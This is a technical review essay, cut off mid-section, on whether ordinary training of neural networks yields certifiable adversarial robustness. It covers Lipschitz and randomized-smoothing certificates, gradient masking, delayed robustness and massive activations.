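# Can ordinary training yield certifiable robustness without targeted defenses?

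## What counts as ordinary training, and what a certificate proves

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. On images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable stability, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with small malicious changes at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the phenomenon. Researchers then proposed many defenses, many of which withstood existing attacks but failed against better ones. Some researchers therefore turned to robustness certificates. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input below a stated size, called the certified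 radius, can alter the model's answer.

Most work on certificates starts from models built or trained to be certifiable. Ordinary training might produce certifiable models without that extra effort. If a model fitted only for accuracy trains long enough or is large enough, or if gradient descent favors suitable solutions, its decision boundaries might end up far enough from its inputs for a proof of robustness to succeed. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what counts as a proof and what counts as ordinary training.

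### Threat models and the size of a change

A claim of robustness is meaningless without a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to an input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model by a distance measure and a budget ε. Given an input x that the classifier labels correctly, the attacker may choose any valid input z within distance ε of x, and succeeds if the classifier scores a wrong class highest at z.

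Most papers measure the size of a change by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. An ℓ∞ attacker may alter every pixel value by up to ε, while an ℓ2 attacker must keep the Euclidean length of the whole change within ε. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels (the full range), a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand pixels by 8.

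For an input with d coordinates, the ℓ2 length of a change is at most √d times its ℓ∞ size. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 coordinates. The square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of size up to r/55.4.

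| Benchmark radius | ℓ2 length | ℓ∞ change covered on CIFAR-10, in brightness levels out of 255 | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65 | certificates for Lipschitz-bounded networks |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | smoothing certificates and attack tests |
| ℓ2, 1 | 1 | 4.6 | smoothing certificates |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | up to 1.74 | 8 | attack tests |

These conventions make results hard to compare. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Croce and Hein attack most of their CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A proof at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers uniform changes of less than one brightness level, whereas the attack may change each pixel by up to eight. Two "robust accuracy" figures for the same images can therefore refer to problems of very different difficulty.

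### What attacks can establish

Empirical robustness is accuracy under known attacks. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient, which measures how the model's loss changes with each input coordinate. PGD repeatedly moves the input a step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the permitted set, projects it back. This works only if the gradient is informative. Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The weight for the correct class is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that class, and the weight for every other class is its own probability. When p is very close to 1, all the weights are close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples even if they are close by, a problem called gradient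 masking. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can cause gradient masking without changing any of the model's decisions.

AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built in response, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third looks for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the ensemble. Across 49 deterministic models with published defenses, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. AutoAttack is still commonly used. *Reducing information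 dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses it and cites its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diversity of attacks.

Gradient masking can also occur in ordinary training, without a deliberate defense. Khromov and Singh (2023) point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* that full convergence under cross-entropy requires the size of the parameters to go to infinity. A network that trains long after it has fitted its data can keep inflating its scores, and its accuracy under PGD may then rise only because its gradients vanish.

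### Robust without proof, and provable without robustness

Even a well-run attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust at that input, but when an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. Certification gives a lower bound. Brau and colleagues define a model as certifiable if some program can take an input and return a nonzero radius within which the prediction provably stays the same.

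Robustness and certifiability are logically independent. Brau and colleagues give the example of a model trained with aggressive data augmentation, which may be hard to fool without offering any way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify, because the distance from an input x to its decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w is the weight vector and b the offset. But it isn't robust if the inputs lie near the boundary, since the certified radii are then tiny.

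Deciding exactly whether a prediction is robust at a given radius is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at networks with about 100,000 activations, and noted that these were tractable only after training that impaired their expressive power. Practical certificates are therefore conservative, meaning that the radius they give may be smaller than the true one but is never larger if the software is correct.

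The proviso about software matters in practice. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of a well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks readily found adversarial examples within that distance.

A correct certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a model can be confidently wrong about an input and still have a valid certificate for its prediction. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a prediction that is provably stable within a given radius. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

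### The Lipschitz certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of scores that a classifier gives to its classes, and let y be the class with the highest score at x. The margin M(x) is the gap between that score and the second highest. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, so that for every change δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

Suppose an attacker adds δ. The score vector then moves by at most L‖δ‖₂ in total. To overturn the prediction, the attacker must close the gap between class y and some rival, and the most efficient way is to split the movement equally, lowering the winner by L‖δ‖₂/√2 and raising the rival by the same amount. The gap shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖₂. No other split does more damage, because for any two numbers a and b the sum |a| + |b| is at most √2 times √(a² + b²). The prediction therefore survives every change shorter than

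radius = M(x) / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this form of the result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Neither a large margin nor a small Lipschitz constant is evidence of robustness on its own.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the point with a single CIFAR-10 image and two networks. One is a ResNet-56, a common image classifier, with no control on its Lipschitz constant. Its margin at the image is 10.2, which looks large, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. By the inequality above, 10.2 ≤ √2 × L × 0.07, so any valid L for this network is at least about 103. With an L that large, the formula gives a certified radius of at most about 0.07. No proof method can certify a larger radius, because the network's prediction changes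 about 0.07 away from the image.

The other network has L equal to 1 by construction, and its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, which implies a margin of about 0.34. That margin is about thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's, but the guarantee reaches more than three times as far as the ResNet-56's could. It exceeds the benchmark radius of 36/255, while the ResNet-56 reaches only half that radius. Robustness therefore can't be judged from the margin alone, though one image is not enough to establish how often ordinary networks come this close to their boundaries.

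### Finding a usable Lipschitz constant

The figure of 103 is only a lower bound on L, and a certificate needs a proven upper bound. Computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so the usual approach is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. This works because if one function stretches distances by at most a factor of A and the next by at most B, the two in sequence stretch them by at most A × B; *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the short proof. For a linear layer the factor is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can lengthen a vector, and ReLU contributes a factor of 1. Multiplying the spectral norms of all layers therefore gives a valid upper bound on L for a plain feed-forward network. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) credits this bound to Szegedy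 and colleagues. The method doesn't work for the standard attention layers of language models, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The product bound takes little compute and is, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but it can be far too pessimistic. Prach and Lampert (2022) explain why in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. Each layer reaches its maximum stretch in one particular direction, and the directions of successive layers seldom line up. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4. With fifty such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound exceeds 10³⁰.

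Real networks show gaps on this scale. Khromov and Singh compared the product bound with a lower bound, the steepest gradient they could find on actual images, for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the product bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. When they searched between the images with the steepest gradients on a smaller ResNet18, the gradients they found were less than twice as steep, so the true L is probably much closer to the lower bound. Training increased both bounds. In a small fully connected network, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. The network did not necessarily become less robust, since margins also grow during training, but the growth does not support the idea that ordinary training keeps L small.

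Ordinary training can fall short of certifiable robustness because the network is fragile or because the proof is weak, and a tighter bound fixes only the second problem. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained without regularization. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median adversarial change that their attack found had a length of 0.97, about eighty times more. They attributed a factor of roughly 40 to the overestimate of L and the remaining factor of two to the use of a single worst-case slope for the whole input space and to other slack. With an exact value of L, the typical certificate would therefore have been nearer 0.5. The ResNet-56 in the earlier example was fragile itself, since very small changes to its inputs could change its predictions.

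### The smoothing certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids the Lipschitz constant of the network altogether. Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier f and build a new classifier g, which takes an input x, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the class that wins the vote. Their theorem says that the answer of g cannot change for any ℓ2 change shorter than

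radius = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate, pA is a lower bound on the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB is an upper bound on the same probability for any other class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, it rises to 0.58.

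The proof finds the base classifier that, among all those with the observed vote at x, loses the most votes when an attacker shifts the input by δ. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its winning class keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) of the votes, which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). Since the base classifier could be this one, no one can certify a larger radius from the vote alone. Brau and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a Lipschitz certificate. After Φ⁻¹ is applied to the vote shares of two classes, the gap between them changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance the input moves, for any f, and the radius is that gap divided by that rate.

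No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling and holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each input, accepted a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was wrong, and needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. The certificate covers only g, the voting procedure. The base model f has no certificate when deployed without the vote, and may be as fragile as before.

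The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful radius. If f cannot recognize noisy images, the vote is either close, which makes the radius small, or wrong, which makes it worthless. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained only on clean photographs to handle heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

### Four degrees of "ordinary"

Strictly, ordinary training means fitting a model to its task with standard losses, data and optimizers, without choosing any loss term, data or architecture for robustness. In practice, training departs from this definition to varying degrees.

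The clearest case of ordinary training is plain training, in which the model only minimizes its loss on the task. The unregularized network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured was trained this way.

Many practitioners also use general-purpose regularizers to improve accuracy on new data or to stabilize training. The most familiar is weight decay, which penalizes large weights. These regularizers still count as ordinary, since nobody adopts them to stop attackers, but some of them affect quantities in the certificate. Tsuzuku and colleagues tested whether this makes a network robust on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Under an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network with weight decay kept 20.98% accuracy and one with a penalty on spectral norms kept 20.35%. A network whose training loss contained the Lipschitz certificate itself kept 55.11%, but lost about two points of accuracy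 on clean images. They attribute part of the gap to batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations, because it cancels the effect of penalties on the weights.

A wrapper around an unchanged model is harder to categorize. Smoothing can use a classifier trained without considering attacks, for instance by having a separate denoising model clean the noisy copies before the vote. Nobody retrains the classifier, so its training is still ordinary, but the deployed system is a different and much slower one, built to obtain a certificate.

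Training aimed at robustness is a targeted defense. Examples include adversarial training, which feeds the model adversarial examples as it learns, and networks whose layers hold L to a fixed value. Hu and colleagues reach 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 with such a network, without extra data. Cohen and colleagues' training on noisy images also counts as a targeted defense because they added the noise to make the certificate larger, even though adding noise can look like routine data augmentation.

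Whether ordinary training yields certifiable robustness depends on how much of this list counts as ordinary. If only the methods up to general-purpose regularizers count, one must show that gradient descent produces margins that are large relative to L without being directed to, and then find a bound on L tight enough to prove it. Counting the wrapper as well makes the requirement much weaker, because the model only has to stay accurate on noisy or denoised inputs, and progress in ordinary accuracy might plausibly achieve that. A buyer who wants to know whether the defense budget can go to zero should use the stricter definition, since the wrapper requires thousands of extra runs of the model for every certified answer.

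## Networks trained long after they fit their data

Under the strictest definition of ordinary training, a developer who wants a more robust model can still train it for longer. Most developers stop soon after test accuracy levels off, which might be too early. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and found that a model could answer every training question correctly, fail on new questions for a long time, and then suddenly start getting those right too. They called this grokking. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reports a similar effect called delayed robustness, in which accuracy under attack rose long after accuracy on the training and test data had levelled off. The paper's experiments are the strongest evidence that ordinary training can make a network robust.

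### A late rise in accuracy under attack

In the main experiment, Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They used Adam, a standard optimizer, with no weight decay or special initialization, and departed from common practice only by leaving out batch normalization. They repeatedly attacked the test images with PGD during training. Accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, and by about 200,000 steps it had almost caught up with accuracy on clean images.

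They used ℓ∞ attacks at radii of 0.03, 0.06, 0.10, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest radius is just under the usual 8/255, and the largest lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 51 levels out of 255. Robustness on that scale would be remarkable. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025), a study of classifiers for scanned ballots, reports 70.69% accuracy under attack for one of the best recent defenses on CIFAR-10. If a network with no defense kept nearly all of its clean accuracy under attack, there would be little reason to use such a defense.

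The late rise also appeared in other settings:

- a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for 100,000 steps
- networks with five convolutional and two linear layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes
- a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet
- a 12-layer GPT-style language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare, which they attacked at a radius of 0.03 in its token embeddings, the vectors that represent the text inside the model.

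The attack was fairly weak. PGD took 100 steps on MNIST but only ten on the other datasets, each of size 0.0156. Ten steps change a pixel value by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the clean image cannot reach the edge of the permitted set at radii of 0.16 and 0.20. Humayun and colleagues also don't state how they scaled the inputs. Many training pipelines divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full range. With that scaling, a radius of 0.03 is about two brightness levels and a radius of 0.20 is about thirteen.

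### Counting linear regions

Humayun and colleagues explain the late rise by the geometry of the network. A ReLU neuron computes w·x + b from its input x and switches on or off at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. As long as no neuron switches, the network is an affine function, F(x) = Ax + c, with a fixed matrix A and vector c. When the input crosses a neuron's boundary, A and c change. These boundaries divide the input space into regions with flat sides, each with its own affine function.

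Local complexity measures how densely these boundaries are packed around a data point. To estimate it, Humayun and colleagues pick 25 random perpendicular directions and place a point 0.005 away on either side of the input along each, which gives 50 points. They run all 50 through the first layer and count the neurons that are on for some points and off for others, since the boundary of each such neuron must cut through the neighborhood. They repeat this at each later layer and add up the counts. The result is approximate because each layer deforms the neighborhood, although they found little deformation at radii up to 0.014. The count doesn't depend on labels, losses or gradients.

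In most runs, local complexity around the data fell at the start of training, rose until the network had roughly fitted its training set, and then fell again. The second fall always began before the late rise in robustness. Humayun and colleagues located the region boundaries with SplineCam, a program that computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. On slices through three training images, these boundaries had concentrated near the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the images. In one MNIST network, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same area farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration, and they have no theory of why it happens or why it happens so late.

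### Large regions and distant decision boundaries

A data point in the middle of a large linear region may still be close to the decision boundary. Suppose that every point within ℓ2 distance δ of an input x lies in the same region. Inside that ball, the gap between the winning score and the score of a rival class j is an affine function, so it reaches zero at a distance of exactly

(F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖a_y − a_j‖₂,

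where a_y and a_j are the rows of A for the two classes. If this distance is less than δ for some rival, the decision boundary runs through the region, and enlarging the region would not move it. If it is greater than δ for every rival, the prediction is proved stable throughout the ball. A large region makes the proof easy, but whether the proof succeeds depends on the gap and the slope.

Local complexity also describes a very small neighborhood. It is measured using 50 points at a distance of 0.005 from the input, while the smallest common benchmark for certificates, an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, is about 28 times larger. For the ResNet18 on Imagenette, the distance was 0.0001. A fall in local complexity shows that the network has become closer to linear very near the data, but it could still be highly nonlinear at benchmark distances.

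Region migration may even make the Lipschitz certificate worse. Humayun and colleagues found that the network's slope was greatest near the decision boundary and that the boundary became sharper at each peak in robustness. If the gap between the top two scores stays at 10 for a distance of 1 and then drops with a slope of 100, the prediction changes at a distance of 1.1, but a certificate that applies the steepest slope everywhere gives a radius of 10/100, or 0.1. A network that became robust in this way would need a certificate based on its behavior near each input.

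### What stops or slows the effect

Batch normalization seems to prevent delayed robustness, or at least to postpone it a great deal. When Humayun and colleagues added it after every convolution in their CIFAR-10 network, the late rise disappeared. They attribute this to where batch normalization places each neuron's boundary. It subtracts from the neuron's input the average over the current batch of data, which, before any learned shift, puts the boundary where its average squared distance to the batch is smallest. Region migration requires the boundaries to move away from the data, so batch normalization works against it. They also say that almost all modern high-performing networks use batch normalization.

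On the full ImageNet dataset, a ResNet18 with batch normalization showed no region migration, and its local complexity kept increasing. Humayun and colleagues report no matching run without batch normalization, so the size of the dataset may also have contributed.

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed the effect in an MNIST network, but in general weight decay could either delay or hasten region migration, depending on the amount. Random labels, which the network can only memorize, delayed migration, and more of them delayed it further. Robustness came earlier when correctly labeled data increased from 1,000 to 60,000 MNIST images, when networks were wider and deeper, and when batches were larger. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that scale will help, since developers already make most of these changes for other reasons.

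Such findings may not fully carry over to practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking in its original sense is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. But they accept that adversarial robustness can keep improving after validation accuracy has levelled off.

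### Massive activations

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with AutoAttack and proposed a cause for region migration. A massive activation is an entry in a network's internal representation that is orders of magnitude larger than almost all the others. Researchers first described massive activations in large language models, where a representation typically contains fewer than ten. Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in ordinary image classifiers.

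The proposed mechanism follows from the distance between a representation x and a neuron's boundary, which is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Suppose one entry x_k is so large that the remaining entries together have length less than η|x_k|, for some η below 1. The large entry contributes |w_k||x_k| to the magnitude of w·x, and the others can cancel at most η|x_k| times the length of the remaining weights. If w_k is 0.6, the remaining weights have length 0.8, b is zero and η is 0.1, the distance is at least (0.6 − 0.08)|x_k|, or 0.52|x_k|. Increasing |x_k| therefore moves the representation away from the boundary. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry the large entry forward, so it has the same effect in later layers.

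Fahradyan and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole fully connected network with residual connections. The proof requires that no neuron's weights cancel the large entry, and it doesn't cover attention or normalization layers. It also allows each layer to stretch distances by up to a factor of 1 + α, where α is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix, so the activation it requires can grow exponentially with depth. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that no neuron switches near the input, which doesn't establish how far the input is from the decision boundary.

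Fahradyan and colleagues ran experiments on several networks:

- a fully connected network with residual connections on MNIST
- a ResNet18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10
- vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette
- a small GPT on Shakespeare
- models from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

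In each case, the largest activations grew and local complexity fell as accuracy under attack rose. The transformers kept their layer normalization, which, unlike batch normalization, did not prevent the effect. In Pythia 1.4B the changes came relatively early in pretraining, without the long delay seen in small networks. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that the changes came sooner because the training set was much larger, which would fit the MNIST results.

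To test whether massive activations cause the effect, they set the largest activations to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy (%) | Consistency under attack (%) | Local complexity |
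|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (vision transformer) | none | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| | 4 random | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | none | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| | 4 random | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| | 6 largest | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| | 6 random | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

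Removing the massive activations raised local complexity and made predictions less stable in all three models, as the theory predicts. But it also seriously reduced clean accuracy, and a damaged network might be less stable for other reasons. The random control doesn't rule this out, because randomly chosen activations are mostly small and removing them changes little. The experiment supports a causal link to region migration better than one to robustness.

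Massive activations may have made Pythia 160M more robust than it would otherwise have been, but even without any suppression, only 6.64% of its predictions survived the attack. The results without suppression matter more for the question of defenses than those with it. The attack adjusts embeddings continuously, which someone typing a prompt cannot do, so these results are not evidence about jailbreaks.

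### How small the tested changes were

Fahradyan and colleagues used a stronger attack than Humayun and colleagues, but at much smaller radii. They do not name the norm, so the comparison below assumes ℓ∞, the norm Humayun and colleagues used and the more favorable reading.

| Network and data | Radius under AutoAttack | Usual ℓ∞ radius | Usual radius divided by tested radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and ViT Tiny on CIFAR-10 | 0.0025 | 8/255 (0.031) | 12.5 |
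| ViT Small on Imagenette | 0.0025 | 8/255 (0.031), as on CIFAR-10 | 12.5 |
| Fully connected network on MNIST | 0.03 | 0.3 | 10 |
| GPT on Shakespeare, embeddings | 0.01 | none | – |
| Pythia 160M on The Pile, embeddings | 0.001 | none | – |

For pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.0025 is about 0.64 of one brightness level. An image file that stores whole brightness levels could not record a change that small. Fahradyan and colleagues don't state their input scaling either, and if they divided by the standard deviation, the changes were about four times smaller. If the suppression test used the same radius, an attacker who could change each pixel by less than one brightness level could alter about 60% of the intact ViT Tiny's predictions.

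The radius is also small by the standards of certification. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 0.0025 has an ℓ2 length of at most 55.4 × 0.0025, or 0.139, just below the certification benchmark of 36/255, or 0.141. Hu and colleagues built a network for certification that reached 73.2% certified accuracy at that benchmark, and this guarantee covers every change that the attack could make. A targeted defense can therefore already prove robustness at this radius, whereas the evidence for long training consists of failed attacks.

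### Robustness or vanishing gradients?

The late rise under PGD could be partly or entirely gradient masking, since a network's scores can keep growing after it has fitted its data. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) studied networks trained with cross-entropy past 100% training accuracy. On small tasks such as modular addition, without regularization, the updates aligned strongly with a direction that multiplies all the scores by a constant.

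Even a modest gap between scores can cause trouble. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, so once the winning score is about 16 higher than the others, the computer rounds the winning class's probability to exactly 1. The correct class's term in the gradient then becomes zero, and if the gap keeps growing, the other classes' terms do too.

Mahmood and colleagues found such failures in undefended classifiers trained to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, one ResNet-20 kept 30.4% accuracy under PGD with a cross-entropy loss. With a loss based directly on the difference between scores, the same attack reduced accuracy to zero at a radius of only 4/255. The cross-entropy result was already implausible, because accuracy under that attack rose to 64.4% at a radius of 255/255, where the attacker may replace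 the image with any other.

The CIFAR-10 ResNet18 that Humayun and colleagues trained was exposed to the same problem. It trained for 200,000 steps without weight decay, and Fahradyan and colleagues, who followed the same setup, used cross-entropy for their ResNets. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, relate the error in the gradient to the gap between the two highest scores. They rescale the scores by that gap before computing the loss, which keeps the gradient usable. Rerunning PGD with this rescaling is a simple check that would show how much of the late rise remains.

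Gradient masking is unlikely to explain all of the results. Local complexity doesn't depend on gradients, and scaling up a neuron's weights and bias together doesn't move its boundary, so the boundaries must really have migrated. For MNIST, Fahradyan and colleagues followed the earlier setup and trained with squared error, which penalizes scores that overshoot their targets and so doesn't push the network to inflate them. Humayun and colleagues also report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose during delayed generalization, though they give no numbers in the text.

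The best evidence against masking is that Fahradyan and colleagues saw the late rise on images under AutoAttack, which doesn't rely on cross-entropy gradients alone. They used a reduced version, with ten steps instead of the standard 100 for the gradient-based attacks and 2,000 queries instead of 5,000 for the gradient-free one, so a full run might lower their figures somewhat. They left out the gradient-free attack on text, which makes masking harder to rule out in the Pythia results. Delayed robustness is probably a real effect at very small radii, but the evidence for the much larger radii in the original CIFAR-10 experiment still depends on a weak form of PGD.

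Ordinary training did produce substantial robustness in one of the ballot experiments. A linear support vector machine, trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, kept 100% accuracy on the tested images at a radius of 32/255. A linear model's gradient points the same way everywhere, so a working gradient attack finds the worst case, which makes this figure nearly as good as a proof. But the task was very easy, and when the training data included ambiguous marks, accuracy fell to 50% at a radius of 4/255.

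### Forcing the effect with a penalty

*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing delayed robustness at the usual radius, and its result with ordinary training is negative. Walker and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional and two linear layers on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images for 36,000 steps, using squared error and weight decay. They attacked it with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, half the usual size. Robustness declined as training went on, the opposite of delayed robustness. Batch normalization cannot explain the decline, because the network had none. However, the training set was small and the run was shorter than the 200,000 steps of the ResNet18 experiment, so robustness might have recovered later.

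Walker and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each score with respect to each input coordinate. Within a linear region, the Jacobian is the matrix A. Training tends to bring this matrix close to rank one, where every score depends on a single combination v·x of the input coordinates. With no constant term, the ranking of the classes changes only where v·x reaches zero, at a distance of |v·x| / ‖v‖ from the input. That distance is greatest when v points in the same direction as x. Walker and colleagues call such a network aligned and prove that alignment is optimal among rank-one Jacobians. The result applies to the affine function of a single region, so it has the same limitation as the argument from region size.

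Minimizing the loss provably leads to alignment if the size of the Jacobian at the training points stays below a fixed bound. Ordinary training doesn't keep the Jacobian bounded, so GrokAlign adds its size to the training loss as a penalty. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty made the network more robust during training, while weight decay alone made it less robust. On a standard MNIST grokking task, GrokAlign reached 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps than the baseline, but this is a gain in generalization, not robustness.

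Weight decay can sometimes have the same effect more slowly. Walker and colleagues tested this on inputs with 40,000 coordinates, of which only the first two mattered. With weight decay alone, the slopes first grew and later shrank, and the network became robust to noise in the irrelevant coordinates only after they shrank. With GrokAlign, this happened considerably earlier. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, had already found that outputs on MNIST and modular addition became less sensitive to random noise after training accuracy reached 100%. They bound the average squared slope at the training points by a product of the squared weight norm and the sharpness of the loss, both of which fell in their runs. However, random noise is a much weaker test than an attack because its direction isn't chosen to do the most damage.

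A Jacobian penalty added to make a network robust is a targeted defense, even though ordinary training sometimes produces the effect it encourages. The penalty also does not certify robustness, because it limits slopes at the training points, while a proof requires a bound on the slopes throughout a neighborhood of each test input.

No published study appears to have reproduced delayed robustness at 8/255 under AutoAttack or computed a certificate for a network that became robust this way. The original MNIST network would be a good first candidate for certification because it has about 800 hidden neurons, far below the limit of roughly 100,000 activations that Cohen and colleagues gave for exact verification. That limit applied to networks trained to make verification easier, but a network this small may be verifiable without such training.

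## What gradient descent prefers in two-layer networks

Nobody has a full theory of delayed robustness, but there is a well-developed theory of what gradient descent does to a network that already fits its training data. Many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the optimizer tends to reach some of them rather than others, a tendency called implicit bias. In a large family of networks, this bias increases a kind of margin, and certifying robustness also requires a large margin. Two-layer networks are simple enough to work out whether the two margins are of the same kind, and in standard ReLU networks the margin that gradient descent increases is mostly not the kind a certificate needs.

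### The margin theorem

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) proved the central result. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights and biases by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^q, for some fixed q. This holds for a plain ReLU network with q layers and no biases, and for a two-layer ReLU network with biases only on its hidden neurons, with q = 2.

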